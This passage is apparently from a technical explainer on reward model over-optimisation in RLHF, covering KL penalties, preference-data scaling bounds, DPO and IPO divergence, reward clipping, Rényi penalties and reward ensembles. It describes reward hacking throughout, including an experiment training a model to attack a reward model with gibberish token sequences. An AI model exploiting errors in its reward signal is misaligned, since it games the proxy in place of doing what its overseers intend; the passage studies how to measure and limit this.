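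"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like early stopping, though this may depend on the training settings. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

The falling gold scores show that errors in real reward models don't behave like independent Gaussian noise, which would slow the gains without reversing them. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and true utility are dependent, perhaps because outputs with large errors trigger features of the reward model that people would dislike.

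More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible responses as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. The limit from M arises because a policy can't systematically pick out good responses that never appeared in a comparison. They recommend letting the KL budget grow roughly as log(pM), since a larger budget adds risk without raising the limit.

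They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, increasing M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold score over a range of n, up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Using 500 times as much data raised √log M by only 40%, so this growth is very slow.

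The exact form is less certain. A line in log M explained 99.0% in the same test. It fitted slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, but √log M fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. The results also describe the best stopping point, which someone without the gold score would have to estimate.

### Preferences without exceptions

A KL penalty can also lose its effect because of how the reward model represents preferences. The standard Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that people prefer y to y′ to

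1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

If everyone prefers y, this probability must be 1, which requires an infinite difference in reward. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show what this does to the optimum, where

log(π(y) / π(y′)) = log(π₀(y) / π₀(y′)) + (r(y) − r(y′)) / β

The left side is infinite whatever the value of β, so the tuned model never generates y′. If the starting model generated the two answers equally often, a model that always generated y would have a KL divergence from it of only log 2, or 0.69 nats. Multiplying that by any finite β gives a finite penalty, which cannot offset an infinite reward.

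In small datasets, preferences often look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y, three independent comparisons all favour it 51% of the time, and a pair compared only once always looks unanimous.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is especially exposed because it trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Let h be the amount by which training has raised log(π(y)/π(y′)). For a comparison that y wins, DPO minimises

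log(1 + exp(−βh))

which keeps falling as h grows. To bring it down to 0.01, h must reach about 4.6 for β = 1 and 46 for β = 0.1. The loss never falls below zero, so the objective stays finite while the log-ratio goes to infinity. The weight β affects how fast h grows but doesn't give it a finite optimum.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF suffers less because its reward models underfit the comparisons, often because they are deliberately regularised, which keeps reward differences finite. Their method, IPO, uses the preference probability, which can't exceed 1, as the reward. In the example with two equally likely answers, y wins every comparison with y′ and ties with itself, so its average reward is 0.75, compared with 0.25 for y′. The best log-ratio is then 0.5/β, which is 0.5 for β = 1 and 5 for β = 0.1, so the choice of β matters again.

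IPO's guarantee covers only outputs that appear in the comparison data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example with three outputs, only two of which appear in that data. The loss fixes the ratio of those two outputs' probabilities but allows almost all the probability to move to the third. If the starting model almost never writes the third output, the KL divergence can be arbitrarily large, even though IPO derives its loss from a KL-penalised objective.

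Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimise in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward and found that the reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted them well. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, did about as well.

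### Bounded rewards and other divergences

Clipping the reward guarantees a finite objective. If we clip the heavy-tailed reward at a maximum of 100, the starting model reaches that limit 0.01% of the time. The optimum reaches it about 1.3% of the time for β = 20 and 89% of the time for β = 5, so β controls the outcome again, but a low value still concentrates training on the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues recommend light-tailed or bounded rewards but do not test them in RLHF. They note that Atari-playing systems commonly clip score changes to between −1 and 1, but warn that clipping can misstate the goal. For example, a stock-trading system with clipped profits would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

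Another approach is to replace KL with a divergence that penalises large probability ratios more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

1/(α − 1) × log E_π₀[(π/π₀)^α]

and it approaches KL as α approaches 1. Moving 0.1% of outputs to rewards above one million costs 0.020 nats of KL but 17.3 nats at order 3. For the reward with tail 1/t², Hölder's inequality shows that a cap of 1 nat at order 3 keeps the average reward below 5. Order 2, which corresponds to the chi-squared divergence, isn't quite enough here because r² has an infinite average under the starting model.

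*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to scale. This covers many heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws such as 1/t². The guarantee also requires a cap on the divergence. A Rényi penalty with a fixed weight, like a KL penalty, leaves the objective unbounded for any heavy-tailed reward, because restricting the reference policy to outputs with reward above t gives a divergence of −log P(r > t) at every order, including KL, and this grows more slowly than t.

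Their experiments nevertheless use a penalty, with a weight of 1. They tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a smaller reward model, and made the reward's tail heavier by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. A stronger reward model supplied the gold score. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the model moved away from its starting point. Under a Rényi penalty of order 2 to 10, it usually rose and then levelled off. They found the same contrast when training a model to attack a reward model with token sequences like those in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. Because the Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than KL, some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty overall.

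Reward ensembles score each output with several reward models and combine the scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic rewards reduced over-optimisation. In one of these, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Taking the lowest score does not remove an error that all the models share.

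*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", since it limits how far the model can move but leaves the faulty reward unchanged. The paper argues for correcting the reward itself, and points to recent large-scale training on reasoning tasks that succeeded without a KL penalty. Those systems used rule-based rewards, such as checking whether an answer is correct, so they needed less protection from the errors of a learned reward.
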